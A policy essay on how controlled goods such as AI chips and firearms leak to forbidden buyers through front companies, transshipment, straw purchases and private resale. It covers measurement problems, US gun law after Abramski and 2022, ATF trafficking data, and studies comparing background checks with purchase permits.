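# How controlled goods leak through straw buyers and resale, and what that means for AI chips

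## What diversion is and how it is measured

Diversion is the movement of a controlled good from a lawful sale to a buyer or use the law forbids. It happens with guns, industrial machinery and the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. It has also happened with the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) since the United States began restricting their export to China in 2022. Governments license sellers, check buyers and punish people who pass goods on, but some goods still get through. Estimates of the share diverted vary widely, partly because the people involved hide what they do and partly because analysts calculate the share from different totals.

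A case from Florida is typical in outline. Between October 2024 and January 2025, according to the US Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), 400 Nvidia A100s, a chip for AI work, went from the United States to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never taken part in a real-estate transaction. Buying such chips inside the United States is lawful in itself. Exporting them to China required a licence, and prosecutors allege that the four people they charged never applied for one, lied about where the chips were going and received more than $3.89 million from China to fund the scheme. (These were charges when the department announced them in November 2025, and no court had yet ruled on them.)

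### Where diversion begins and ends

There is no generally agreed definition of diversion. The UN Group of Governmental Experts acknowledged this in *Diversion typology* (2020), a paper on ammunition, and defined diversion as movement, "physical, administrative or otherwise", from the legal to the illicit realm. "Administrative" movement includes a crate changing owners on paper without leaving its warehouse. *Diversion Analysis Framework* (Malaret Baldo, Martinez Miralles and colleagues, 2023) describes diversion as rerouting or appropriation contrary to national or international law, which can happen at any point in the transfer or long after delivery. When goods cross borders, diversion can occur if any one of the states involved has not authorised the transfer, according to *Preventing Diversion*, an article on the Arms Trade Treaty. A shipment can therefore be authorised by the exporting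 state and still be diverted. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors governments' compliance with the UN drug treaties, has the simplest definition of the four, movement from "licit sources to illicit channels".

From here on, "diversion" refers only to cases in which somebody sold the goods willingly. The UN experts also include theft, but that is a separate problem because better checks on buyers do nothing to prevent it, though better locks help.

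Smuggling, the unlawful movement of goods across a border, overlaps with diversion whenever the goods had a lawful first sale, as the chips in Florida did. Cocaine never had one. There is no honest seller to question about it and no sales record to follow. (The chemicals that went into it often did have a lawful seller, which is why drug control reaches back to them.)

Illegal manufacture also doesn't count as diversion. The UN Group of Governmental Experts lists craft and cottage production of ammunition among the other ways unauthorised users get supplies. Illegal manufacture still matters to anyone trying to stop diversion, because a buyer who can't buy from shops may turn to a workshop. The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) has seen this source grow. Its *Summary and Conclusions* on trafficking investigations from 2017 to 2021 ranks unlicensed gun making among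 the top ten channels, whereas two decades earlier it was barely present.

What counts as diversion changes when export rules change. Washington began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China under licence in December 2025, so an H200 that would have been contraband six months earlier is now legal if it arrives with a licence. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered the mainland since the change.

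### Four controlled goods

Firearms are the most familiar case. In the United States, a licensed dealer must run a background check on the buyer, and federal law bars several categories of people, including convicted felons, from having a gun.

Precursors are chemicals that become part of an illegal drug, and many have large lawful markets. Pseudoephedrine is both a cold remedy and a starting material for methamphetamine. Nearly every state has joined the 1988 UN convention. Under it, according to officials at the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), governments monitor both international trade in precursors and their domestic distribution. INCB credits its pre-export notification system with containing diversion from international trade, and reports that the remaining diversion is increasingly domestic.

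Machine tools are powered machines that cut and shape metal. The most precise computer-controlled ones make parts for cars and aircraft, but they can also make parts for missiles and submarines. Goods like these, with both civilian and military uses, are called dual-use goods.

AI chips are processors built for training and running AI models. Analysts usually count them in "H100-equivalents", which compare each chip's computing power with that of Nvidia's H100. A chip is small, expensive and useful for years, and a customer can use it remotely from another continent.

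### The chain of sale

A controlled good typically passes from its maker to a distributor, a seller, a first buyer, perhaps a reseller, and then the end user, the person or organisation that uses it. Goods can leak at each of these handovers, in a different way at each one.

Goods can be diverted at the factory if some of the output is never recorded. The UN Group of Governmental Experts calls this illicit overproduction and counts it as diversion from manufacture, though it is closer to illegal manufacture as defined above because no lawful sale is involved. Shipments can also disappear in transit between maker and distributor, or between distributor and seller. The experts describe transactions that are entirely proper on paper but never take place. A subtler method is transshipment, which means sending goods through a third country so that the final destination does not appear on the first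 export papers. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer interviewed in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), described the usual pattern as an export from the United States to a country such as Turkey, the United Arab Emirates or the Maldives, and from there to Russia or China.

Sellers can knowingly take part in diversion. Under 2% of the trafficking investigations that ATF reviewed involved corrupt licensed gun dealers, but those cases averaged 57 guns each, compared with about 11 for straw purchasing cases. More often, the seller is honest and the buyer is not who they appear to be. A straw buyer is a person or firm that passes the checks and buys on behalf of someone hidden from the seller. A front company poses as the real user of the goods, as Janford Realtor allegedly did. Where the law caps the size of a purchase, a buyer can split a large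 order into smaller ones under the limit.

After the first sale, the good belongs to someone who may have no licence and keep no records. If that owner sells it on, the transaction is a private resale, and US federal law requires no background check for a private gun sale. Small resales add up, and arms researchers call it the "ant trade" when many minor shipments put a large stock into unauthorised hands over time.

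The last kind of leak involves no handover. An approved buyer can keep the good and put it to a forbidden use or, with AI chips, leave the hardware in a lawful data centre and rent its computing power over a network to someone who could not legally buy the chips. Grunewald notes that US rules generally allow this remote access as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. Most remote access is therefore a substitute for diversion and falls outside the strict definition.

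Real schemes combine these. A re-export sends the good back to an earlier stage of the chain, with new papers and a new seller. Most buyer checks happen once, at the first sale, when a well-prepared front company is most convincing.

### What the diverter stands to gain

Prohibition creates a price gap. If lawful buyers pay one price and forbidden buyers, who have fewer places to go, pay more, then anyone who can stand between them has an opportunity. Whether it is worth taking comes down to simple arithmetic:

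expected gain = (grey-market price − lawful price) − handling cost − (chance of being caught × loss if caught)

In an example with invented numbers, a chip has a lawful price of 100 and a grey-market price of 160. Handling costs 20, which covers freight, false papers and a middleman's cut. The diverter has a 10% chance of being caught, and would then lose 200 in fines, legal costs and other consequences of a conviction. The expected profit is 160 − 100 − 20 − (0.10 × 200) = 20. At a 25% chance of being caught, it falls to −10, and a sensible diverter would not go ahead. The break-even chance is 20%, where the expected penalty of 40 equals the profit left after handling.

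The formula counts the grey-market price as income to the diverter, so if agents seize the chip before delivery, the loss must also include the 160 the diverter never received.

An enforcement agency can change several of these terms. Doubling the loss to 400 halves the break-even chance to 10%. Forcing the diverter to set up a more elaborate front raises the handling cost. The grey-market price is harder to control because it tends to rise when enforcement works and supply gets scarce. Greg Thomas, whose firm watches the grey market in semiconductors, told Gerut that export controls had produced this kind of scarcity and that "the money is just too good." *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research institute Epoch AI, suggests that smuggled chips may resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which puts the invented 160 toward the low end.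 At a resale price of 200, the diverter in the example would carry on until the chance of being caught reached 40%.

Many diverters are neither careful nor well informed, although the discussion so far has assumed they are both. Gerut reports on court records alleging that two business partners, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng, discussed finding Chinese buyers for Nvidia chips, with profits in the millions per order. Zheng allegedly told Kelly to delete every mention of China because it would draw the US government's attention. When Kelly replied that other people had already seen the details, Zheng allegedly answered that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". Deterrence depends on the risk of punishment a person perceives, so a middleman who thinks that risk is near zero will go ahead despite almost any penalty.

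In the same case, a third man allegedly placed a $170 million order in October 2023 for 750 servers, 600 of them with chips that needed a licence for China. One company's compliance controls stopped it. The group then allegedly tried to buy another 500 servers, and that deal also failed. The arrests came in March 2026. The formula omits attempts that sellers turn away, and such an attempt may take the would-be buyer no more than some forged documents and a few weeks. Good checks can stop an order but leave the same people free to try other suppliers, for years if investigators are slow. Rybicki told Gerut that most export cases take years.

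But repeated shipments also increase a diverter's overall chance of being caught. With an independent 10% risk on each of ten shipments, the chance of being caught at least once is 65%. Any estimate of the risk therefore needs to be labeled as per shipment or over the diverter's whole career.

The formula fits state-backed buyers worst. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) lists university acquisitions among the active routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reach China. A public university has a budget and a research programme but no resale margin to protect. A government that wants the goods badly enough can raise the grey-market price until some middleman accepts the risk, and its own officials may never come within reach of a foreign court. Epoch AI points out that reselling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so the penalty term applies mainly to the people who divert them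 from the lawful market and take them across the border.

### Counting what nobody reports

Almost everything known about diversion comes from cases that were detected. Malaret Baldo and colleagues built their framework from detected and well-documented incidents, and the UN Group of Governmental Experts caution that their typology does not explore how frequent each kind is. Such catalogues are good evidence that a method exists but poor evidence of how common it is, because they leave out diversion that nobody detected.

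The detected cases are also a skewed sample, because they depend on where investigators look. Between 2017 and 2021, the share of gun-trafficking investigations that began with a referral from ATF's crime-gun intelligence centres, which analyse guns recovered by police, rose from 13% to 33%. A change in the mix of cases over those years may therefore reflect a change in trafficking or in how agents found it. Investigations involving more than 250 guns made up under 1% of the cases but almost 59% of the guns, so missing even a handful of them would badly understate the total, however many small cases the files contain.

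One way to estimate total diversion is to guess what fraction is detected and scale up from the known cases. For example, suppose investigators know of 1,000 diverted goods. If they detect 80% of diversion, the total is 1,250, and if they detect 10%, it is 10,000. For AI chips, Epoch AI used a range of about 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, guided by estimated detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. The analogy is reasonable but isn't direct evidence about chips, and Epoch AI's analysts concede that the evidence does not let them choose confidently between the ends of the range.

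Other methods look for gaps in records where diverted goods should appear. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares two countries' customs figures. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. National trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as when one customs office records the country of manufacture and the other records the country of dispatch. The comparison therefore supports a suspicion of smuggling but doesn't show how much was smuggled.

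Audits have the same weakness, because they can show that goods are missing, but it takes a second inquiry to establish that they were diverted. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and when Nvidia checked in late 2025 it found about 86,000. The other 50,000 might have been in China or in a warehouse nobody had visited yet. Nvidia later said that after further visits it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Grunewald observes that Nvidia has not said how many it found at the extra sites. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

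Analysts can also estimate diversion by counting the sellers in the market where the goods are banned and multiplying by a typical volume per seller. This works because grey-market vendors have to let customers find them, so reporters can find them too. The method misses buyers who arrange their own imports. Epoch AI used both this method and a scaled-up count of known diversions, and the results overlapped. The overlap is somewhat reassuring, though both estimates draw on a few of the same reported cases.

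### A share of which total?

A leakage rate is diverted goods as a share of some total. The two totals in common use can give very different rates for the same goods, so even an analyst who knew the true number of diverted goods would have to choose a total before stating a rate.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that chipmakers sell 1,000,000 chips in a year and 20,000 of them end up with a forbidden buyer, who gets another 10,000 from domestic factories. The leak is 2% of all lawful sales but two thirds of the forbidden buyer's supply (20,000 out of 30,000). Diverted chips can therefore make up most of an embargoed country's supply even when 98% of sales go where they should.

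One rate can also change while the other stays the same. If the forbidden buyer's own factories raise their output from 10,000 chips to 60,000, diverted chips fall from two thirds of its supply to a quarter but remain 2% of sales. Enforcement plays no part in the drop. Real figures show a similar gap. Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's.

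The share of sales diverted is the fair measure for a seller judging its own checks, but it indicates very little about what the forbidden buyer can now do, which is what export controls exist to limit. For controls on AI chips, the share of supply is usually the better measure. Either percentage is nearly useless without the total.

Estimates of the diverted share also depend on which chips are counted as diverted. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. This is a larger share than Epoch AI's, partly because it includes rented chips that never entered the country. Including attempted exports can also raise a count. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025. Their case involved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips "exported and attempted to export", according to the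 Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Epoch AI's table of diverted chips counts the case as 1,776 H100s, the number believed to have reached China.

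## Straw buyers and private resellers of firearms

Under American law, almost all checks on gun buyers happen at licensed dealers. Someone who can't pass the check can send another person, a straw buyer, to buy the gun, or can buy from a private owner, who doesn't have to check buyers under federal law. Federal investigators come across straw buyers and unlicensed sellers about equally often. The law treats the two very differently, but they are harder to tell apart than they seem.

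### A lie on a form

Anyone who buys a gun from a licensed dealer fills in ATF Form 4473, which the dealer must keep. The buyer gives a name, address and date of birth, shows photo identification and answers questions about criminal convictions and other legal bars to owning a gun. The dealer then submits the details to the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System. The buyer must also state on the form whether he is the "actual transferee/buyer". The form carries a warning that anyone acquiring the gun on behalf of someone else is not the actual buyer, and that the dealer cannot transfer the gun to that person.

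In its original legal sense, a straw purchase means falsely answering "yes" to that question. Federal law had no separate offence of straw purchasing until 2022, so prosecutors relied on two general ones. The first is lying to a dealer about any fact "material to the lawfulness of the sale". The second is making a false statement about information the dealer must keep on record, whether or not it is material.

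Appeals courts disagreed about whether the lie mattered when the hidden buyer could have bought the gun openly. The case that settled the question began when Bruce Abramski, a former police officer, offered to buy a Glock 19 pistol for his uncle, Angel Alvarez, because he thought his old police identification would get him a discount. Alvarez sent him a $400 cheque with "Glock 19 handgun" on the memo line. Two days later Abramski bought the pistol, affirming that he was the actual buyer and passing the background check. He then transferred it to Alvarez, who could also legally own it. Federal agents found the receipt when they searched Abramski's home while investigating a different crime.

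In *Abramski v. United States*, Justice Elena Kagan (2014) upheld the conviction for a five-to-four majority of the Supreme Court. Her main argument was that the law's system of checks and records would fail if it applied only to the person at the counter. A felon could hire anyone with a clean record, and the dealer would identify, check and write down the wrong person. That argument covers hidden buyers who are barred from having guns, but Alvarez was not barred. For him she relied on the law's other purpose, helping police trace guns. Many people who plan crimes are still eligible to buy, and they could use straw buyers to acquire guns without appearing in a dealer's records. In one earlier case, an eligible buyer did this to build up an arsenal for an attack on the federal government.

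Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the four dissenters on the Supreme Court, answered that in ordinary English a shop sells to whoever walks in, pays and leaves with the goods. If he gave his son $10 to buy milk and eggs, nobody would say the shop had sold them to the father. His better argument was that the government was inconsistent, because it accepted that a person who buys a gun as a gift, as a raffle prize or to resell immediately is the true buyer, although in each case the gun goes to somebody the dealer never sees. Kagan replied that Congress had chosen to regulate dealers' sales and leave the second-hand market largely alone, and that a person who sends a straw buyer is dealing with the shop in every way but the most formal. Her reply explains why the law treats straw buyers differently from people who buy guns to give away or resell, but it doesn't help a dealer tell them apart.

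### The offences created in 2022

Critics sometimes dismissed the false-statement cases as mere paperwork violations, too minor to deter gun trafficking, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). In June 2022 Congress added two offences with heavier penalties. Section 932 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime to buy a gun for someone else while knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, any of three things about that person:

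- the law bars the person from having a gun
- the person intends to use it in a felony, a terrorist crime or drug trafficking
- the person intends to pass it to someone in either of those groups.

The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison, or 25 if the buyer knew or had reason to believe that someone would use the gun in such a crime. Section 933, on trafficking, also carries up to 15 years. It covers anyone who passes a gun to a person whose possession of it would be a felony, and anyone who knowingly receives one in those circumstances. Under either section, a convicted person forfeits the proceeds and may face a fine of twice the gross profit.

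Unlike the older offences, section 932 requires no lie and no licensed dealer, so it also applies to someone who buys from a private seller on a felon's behalf. But it is narrower in that the intended recipient must be barred from having a gun or have unlawful plans for it. Abramski, whose uncle could lawfully own the Glock, would not have broken section 932 on the facts the Court described.

Congress also told the US Sentencing Commission to make sure that straw buyers "without significant criminal histories" receive sentences long enough to deter them, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A straw buyer is useful only if he can pass the background check, so he will often be a first offender, and judges tend to be lenient with first offenders. Congress also brought both new offences under the federal wiretapping, racketeering and money-laundering laws, which should make it easier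 to prosecute recruiters of straw buyers, since the recruiters never sign a form themselves.

### Gifts, favours and second thoughts

Under the instructions for Form 4473, a mother who uses her own money to buy a shotgun for her adult son is the actual buyer. Scalia pointed out that this is true even if the son asked for that specific gun, as long as he doesn't pay her and she isn't acting as his agent. If he gives her the money first, she is a straw buyer, though the dealer may see no difference between the two sales.

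Paying with her own money wouldn't protect a mother who bought a gun for her son if she knew he was a felon, because section 932 applies to a purchase "for" someone in a barred category, no matter who pays. According to ATF, buyers must now also state on the form whether they intend to pass the gun to such a person.

It is a crime to buy a gun with a relative's money while claiming to be the actual buyer, even if the relative could lawfully buy it himself. Abramski did this for his uncle. If he had answered honestly, the sale would have ended and his uncle would have had to go to a dealer himself. The rule is meant to make the real buyer deal with the dealer directly.

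In May 2026 ATF proposed to define straw purchasing in its regulations. The draft would exempt genuine gifts, purchases by parents for children under 21, and purchases where one spouse pays and both live at the same address, but none of these exemptions would apply to a gun meant for a prohibited person, according to *Cracking Down on Straw Buys* (2026) by the regulatory tracker PolicyRisk. A companion proposal would change Form 4473 to ask in plain words whether the customer is making a "straw purchase", according to American Rifleman's *ATF Proposes Changes to Form 4473*.

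Someone who buys a rifle for himself and sells it a month later is not a straw buyer, because his answer to the dealer was true when he gave it. Even a plan to resell the rifle would not make him one. The government conceded in *Abramski* that a customer who resells a gun immediately is still its true purchaser. A straw buyer has an arrangement with the eventual owner before the sale. Prosecutors have to prove that arrangement, and few defendants leave evidence as clear as the cheque in *Abramski*, which had the name of the gun written on it.

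Since 1986, it has been a federal crime for a private owner to sell a gun to someone he knows, or reasonably should know, cannot legally possess one. But federal law does not require him to check. In most states, he can lawfully sell a gun to a stranger for cash unless he has reason to be suspicious, and the sale leaves no federal record.

### When a reseller becomes a dealer

Private resellers need a federal licence if they are "engaged in the business" of dealing in guns. Since 2022, that has meant devoting time and labour to repeatedly buying and reselling guns, predominantly to earn a profit. Before then, a seller's main aim had to include earning a livelihood as well as a profit, which let many part-time traders argue that they were hobbyists.

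In one example from ATF's *Revising Regulations Defining “Engaged in the Business” as a Dealer in Firearms* (2026), a person buys ten handguns of the same model to resell and starts selling them at a flea market three days later. That person is a dealer from the first repeated sales, even if only two guns are sold. In another example, a person who sells two guns from a personal collection in two isolated deals is not a dealer.

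The flea-market trader may not have lied to anyone. He was the actual buyer of all ten handguns, and he passed the check himself. His offence is selling without a licence, and therefore without running checks or keeping records. Unlike a straw buyer, who already has a customer when he walks into the shop, an unlicensed dealer can look for customers afterwards. A better question on Form 4473 might catch a few straw buyers but would not stop unlicensed dealers. Some people are both, and a straw buyer may be buying for an unlicensed dealer who wants to keep his own name out of the records.

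The line between a dealer and a collector who sells a lot is contested. ATF tried to clarify it with a rule published in the Federal Register as *Definition of Engaged in the Business as a Dealer in Firearms* (2024). The rule presumed that anyone who repeatedly resold guns within 30 days of buying them was a dealer, unless the seller produced contrary evidence. It applied the same presumption to repeated resale within a year if the guns were still like new in their original packaging, or were all of the same make and model. It did not change the treatment of ordinary private sales within a state.

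Gun owners' groups and several states sued. A federal court in Texas blocked enforcement of the rule against the plaintiffs in June 2024, and one in Alabama found in September 2025 that ATF had exceeded its authority. The Texas court struck the rule down in 2026 after the Justice Department dropped its appeal, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. ATF now wants to delete the presumptions. It argues that they risked making sellers prove their innocence, and says its field offices found no civil case that cited them. The absence of such cases is weak evidence about whether the presumptions could have worked, since ATF had brought only two relevant proceedings against licensees since publishing the rule. Everytown's *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Revising Regulations Defining ‘Engaged in the Business’”* (2026) urges the agency to keep the presumptions as guidance for sellers.

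The rule's status was still unsettled in late 2026. In October, ATF was appealing a decision on it, according to *Cekada Explains ATF's Appeal of 'Engaged in the Business' Rule Decision* (Knighton, 2026). In mid-November, *Repeal*, ATF's web page on its rule changes, still listed the deletion as a proposal. The statute hasn't changed, so the flea-market trader needs a licence whatever happens to the rule.

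### What 9,708 investigations contain

The largest dataset on how guns leak comes from a survey of ATF agents, who reported on 9,708 trafficking investigations from 2017 to 2021. Agents could select any of 18 channels for each investigation, and they identified at least one in 8,373 of them. The table below gives the totals from ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used*, and one investigation can appear in several rows.

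| Channel | Investigations | Share of 8,373 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed dealer | 3,404 | 40.7% |
| Straw buyer or straw-buying ring | 3,305 | 39.5% |
| Theft from a licensed dealer | 1,452 | 17.3% |
| Theft from a private person | 664 | 7.9% |
| Illegal export | 649 | 7.8% |
| Online marketplace | 298 | 3.6% |
| Gun show, flea market or auction | 250 | 3.0% |
| Licensed dealer as trafficker | 136 | 1.6% |

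Some rows name a kind of seller and others a place of sale, so an unlicensed dealer at a gun show can appear in two rows. Straw buying and unlicensed dealing occurred together more often than any other pair of channels, in 778 investigations, or about 41% of those with more than one channel.

The mix of straw buying and unlicensed dealing varies by region. In the Southwest, agents found straw buyers in 44% of cases and unlicensed dealers in 42%. In the Northwest, the figures were 16% and 49%. Nationally, straw buying rose from 38.1% of cases in 2017 to 42.6% in 2021, while unlicensed dealing fell to 36.5% in 2020 and then recovered to 43.8%.

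ATF had published a similar report two decades earlier, in 2000. Kagan noted in a footnote to her opinion that straw buyers appeared in almost half of the investigations in that report, so they have long been one of the main channels. The share of investigations involving licensed dealers who trafficked guns themselves fell sharply, from almost 9% in the 2000 report to 1.6% in the later one. ATF suggests that better screening of licence applicants, better regulation or better conduct by dealers may be responsible, but warns that the two studies used different methods and data. Agents may also have opened fewer cases against dealers, and we can't tell from the counts alone how much each of these factors contributed.

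Nor can they show where most trafficked guns come from. An investigation of one man who bought two pistols for a friend counts the same as an investigation of a shop that sold hundreds off the books. There were about 24 straw-buying investigations for every one that involved a corrupt dealer, but multiplying the cases by ATF's averages of 11 and 57 guns gives roughly 36,000 guns from straw buying and 7,800 from corrupt dealers, which is fewer than five to one. (This is only a rough calculation, because agents may not have known the number of guns in every case, and the overlapping categories count some guns more than once.)

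Jurisdiction also distorts the shares. ATF investigates thefts from licensed dealers, but state and local police handle most thefts from private homes. The 7.9% for private theft therefore reflects the cases that reach federal agents and probably understates how many trafficked guns were stolen from private owners.

### Why the check misses a straw buyer

A background check compares one person's name with a list of disqualifying records. When a felon sends his girlfriend to buy a pistol, the dealer examines her identification and runs her name, and the check correctly shows that she may own a gun. Kagan describes cases in which the real buyer goes to the shop with the straw buyer, picks out the weapon, hands over the money and takes the gun on the way out, all without giving his own name.

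More complete criminal records would not stop straw purchases, because the records on the person checked are already accurate. The check does not establish who is paying for the gun or who will end up with it. For that, the system relies on the buyer to answer Form 4473 honestly and on the dealer to notice suspicious behavior. Dealers must also report anyone who buys more than one handgun within five business days, but a trafficking ring can avoid this by spreading its purchases over several people.

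Straw purchases also make sales records less useful for tracing guns. If police recover the pistol at a crime scene, the trace leads to the girlfriend, who may be willing to name the man she bought it for or may barely know him. In one case Kagan cites, the straw buyer of military-style rifles that later turned up among Mexican gang members knew the customer only as "El Mano". But a straw buyer leaves her own name and a signed false statement with the dealer, which is more than most middlemen in other trades leave. She carries most of the risk of being caught and may earn only a small fee. Measures that make straw buyers feel more likely to be caught may therefore work even though the check can't detect them.

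### Two ways to reach private sales

Surveys suggest that Americans get 28% to 43% of their guns from sources other than licensed dealers (Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues, 2026, *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies*). States have tried two ways of regulating these transfers.

Universal background checks, which researchers also call comprehensive background checks, extend point-of-sale checks to private sales. Typically the seller and buyer go to a licensed dealer, who runs the same check on the buyer as for a gun from the dealer's own stock.

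A purchase permit moves the background check earlier. The buyer applies to the state or local police, often gives fingerprints, and waits while officials search local, state and federal records. He then needs the permit to buy from any seller (Doucette, Meyerson and colleagues, 2024, *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*). The check at a dealer's counter normally takes minutes, and federal law lets the sale go ahead if the FBI hasn't finished within three business days.

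A permit office can't detect a hidden buyer any more than a dealer can, so a straw buyer with a clean record can still get a permit. But she first has to deal with the police, and perhaps give fingerprints, to do a favour that previously took an afternoon. Diversion therefore takes more effort, and probably seems riskier to the diverter. A permit also gives an honest private seller an easy way to check a stranger.

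### Comparing checks with permits

*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) is the broadest comparison of the two designs. It covers 48 states from 1976 to 2022, with one observation per state per year, or 2,256 in all. It excludes New Hampshire and Vermont because they had too few deaths for reliable rates. It uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a state that adopts a law with the change over the same years in states that don't. For example, if the gun homicide rate falls by 20% in the adopting state and by 10% elsewhere, the adopting state ends up at 80% of its old rate, when the general trend would have put it at 90%. The estimated effect of the law is therefore a reduction of about 11%.

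Siegel's equation does this for all the states at once:

ln(homicide rate) = β₁ × (universal check only) + β₂ × (permit for all guns) + controls + state effect + year effect + error

Each law is coded as 1 from the second year after enactment, for as long as it is in force, and 0 otherwise. The state effect absorbs lasting differences between states, such as Mississippi's high homicide rate and Maine's low one, and the year effect absorbs national swings. The controls include poverty, unemployment, incarceration, other crime and three other kinds of gun law. Because the outcome is a logarithm, a coefficient β means a percentage change of exp(β) − 1, so the permit result below corresponds to a β₂ of about −0.20.

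Universal background checks without a permit requirement were not associated with a reduction in gun homicide. The estimate was a 3.7% increase (95% confidence interval from a 5.3% decrease to a 13.6% increase). States that required a permit for every gun had gun homicide rates 18.3% lower than the model otherwise predicted (interval from 1.9% to 32.0% lower). Siegel also looked at homicides without guns, which a gun permit shouldn't affect much, and found no significant change. This makes it less likely that permit states were simply becoming safer overall.

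Charbonneau and colleagues tested universal background checks using gun robberies and gun assaults, which are much more common than homicides. They studied Colorado, Delaware, Oregon, Vermont and Washington, which adopted the checks between 2013 and 2018. They compared each state with a "synthetic" one, a blend of states without such a law, weighted to track the real state's crime rates over the 15 years before the change. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after the change. On average, the real states had 0.5 more gun robberies and 0.4 more gun assaults per 100,000 people than the synthetic ones, but neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

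That null result is imprecise. The interval for robberies runs from 9.7 fewer to 8.4 more per 100,000. The study's figures imply an average rate of around 30, so a fall of almost a third would still fit the data. The study could therefore have missed an effect as large as Siegel's 18% for permits. The crime data are also incomplete. Local police report them voluntarily, and for one state more than 60% of the data on gun assaults was missing.

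Even so, there are good reasons to expect a small effect. Earlier studies of Colorado, Delaware and Washington suggest that buying behaviour changed little after the laws took effect, and in a 2019 national survey, 22% of gun owners in states that require a check had acquired their latest gun without one. Charbonneau and colleagues also cite studies of individuals which suggest that refusing a sale does reduce later crime. The effect may be small because too few of the dangerous sales go through the check, and because straw buyers pass it when they take it.

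### How far to trust the permit result

Siegel acknowledges that causation could run the other way, since states with low or falling homicide may be more likely to pass permit laws. He argues that his method guards against this because a steady decline that continued after the law would not register as a change. I would not rely on that defence. If homicide was already falling faster in permit states than elsewhere, their average rate relative to other states will be lower after the law than before it, even if the law did nothing. Fixed state and year effects alone don't remove that difference, and his adjustment for the link between one year's rate and the next only partly helps. In half of the states that adopted permits, the trend before the law did differ moderately from the trend elsewhere.

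Permit states also regulate guns more heavily in general. In 2022 the seven states that required permits for every gun had between 39 and 79 gun laws each, while 36 of the other 41 states had 25 or fewer. Siegel controls for three kinds of law, so many other gun laws might explain part of the apparent effect of permits.

Few states have changed their permit laws, so most of the evidence comes from a handful of cases. According to Doucette and colleagues, Connecticut (1995) and Maryland (2013) are the only states in the past 30 years to adopt handgun permit laws that are still in force. It also matters how studies classify these states. Siegel counts Maryland as a state with universal checks only, because its permit doesn't cover all guns, but Doucette and colleagues treat it as one of their main tests of permits.

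Another analysis compared hospital admissions for gun injuries with rates in synthetic states. Admissions in Maryland fell 32.3% below the synthetic rate after it adopted permits, and admissions in Missouri rose 35.7% above it after the state repealed its permit law in 2007. The opposite results for adoption and repeal are encouraging. But the gaps had begun to drift slightly in those directions before the laws changed, Maryland had only three years of data afterwards, and North Carolina alone made up about three quarters of the synthetic Missouri.

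Michigan may be the most informative case for private resale. In 2012 it dropped the permit requirement for purchases from licensed dealers but kept it for private sales, and Doucette and colleagues found no significant change in admissions. We would expect this if permits mainly matter in private sales, where there is no federal check. But the data cover only one state and four years, so the result could also be chance.

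All of these studies measure violence, which is several steps removed from diversion. Doucette and colleagues cite the closest thing to a direct measure, a survey of people with experience of Baltimore's underground gun market. After Maryland's permit law took effect, 40% of respondents said guns had become harder to find.

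## Making the seller answerable: evidence from gun dealers

Background checks and permits act on the buyer. But a straw buyer also has to get past a licensed dealer, who can refuse the sale, and there are far fewer dealers than buyers. *The Underground Gun Market* (Cook and Pollack, 2017) reports that, with few exceptions, guns used in crime start out in a licensed dealer's shop. It also argues that offenders have typically not had their guns for long, so the flow of guns to them matters more than the 270 million or so already in private hands. If that's right, more careful dealers could reduce the supply to offenders fairly quickly. Several American cities have tried to make dealers more careful, mostly through undercover stings and lawsuits.

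### Tracing a gun to a shop

When police recover a gun, they can ask ATF to trace it. ATF uses the serial number to follow the gun from its maker, through any distributor, to the dealer who first sold it. The dealer's copy of Form 4473 names the buyer, and the trace normally ends there. *Disproportionate sales of crime guns among licensed handgun retailers* (Wintemute, 2009) cites an estimate that at least 85% of crime guns change hands again before police recover them, so the buyer on record is usually not the person who had the gun when police found it.

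Researchers call the time between a gun's retail sale and its recovery by police "time to crime". A short time to crime suggests that the buyer never meant to keep the gun. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* (Laqueur, McCort and colleagues, 2023) describes less than three years as a possible sign of illegal activity and less than one year as a very strong one. Most studies of dealers therefore count the guns that police recover within a year of sale.

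The one-year limit addresses a common complaint from dealers. One dealer gave The Trace (2022), a news site that covers gun violence, the example of a 75-year-old who buys a gun to protect his home. After he dies, his children sell it, and if it later turns up at a crime scene, the trace leads back to the shop. Few guns with that history would reach a crime scene within a year.

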